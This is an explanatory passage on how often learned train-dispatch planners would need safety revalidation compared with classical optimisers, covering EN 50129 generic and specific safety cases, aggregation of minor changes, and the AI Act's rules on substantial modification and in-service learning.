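A classical optimiser needs less revalidation after a track change if its code and constraints remain the same. Engineers enter the new layout, check the data and test the affected area, and the solver still calculates an optimality gap for each plan. But a missing signal or wrong running time can make every plan unusable. Changing the objective also requires new tests of delay and fairness, even though the optimiser involves no training.

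EN 50129 distinguishes the safety case for a generic product or application from the case for a specific installation. For a learned planner, the generic case could cover the training process, the simulator's design and the connection to the interlocking. The specific case would then cover one set of weights on one network. Stuttgart could reuse much of the generic case from Magdeburg but would need its own results for the trained planner.

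The rules also make it harder to avoid review by splitting a major change into small ones. Under the railway's common safety method, the company has to consider recent minor changes together. Ten small retrainings could therefore amount to a significant change even if each looked harmless.

For high-risk systems that fall directly under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. The Act exempts changes that a system makes as it continues to learn in service, if the supplier defined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. For example, a road signal supplier might set limits on how far the planner could adjust its timings. It would be much harder to define in advance what a neural network could learn from future traffic.

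Frequent learning can also leave too little time to test each version. In the earlier example, even the dispatching aid above an interlocking needed 30 hours without a conflicting proposal. A planner that retrained every night would become a new version before it had completed those hours.
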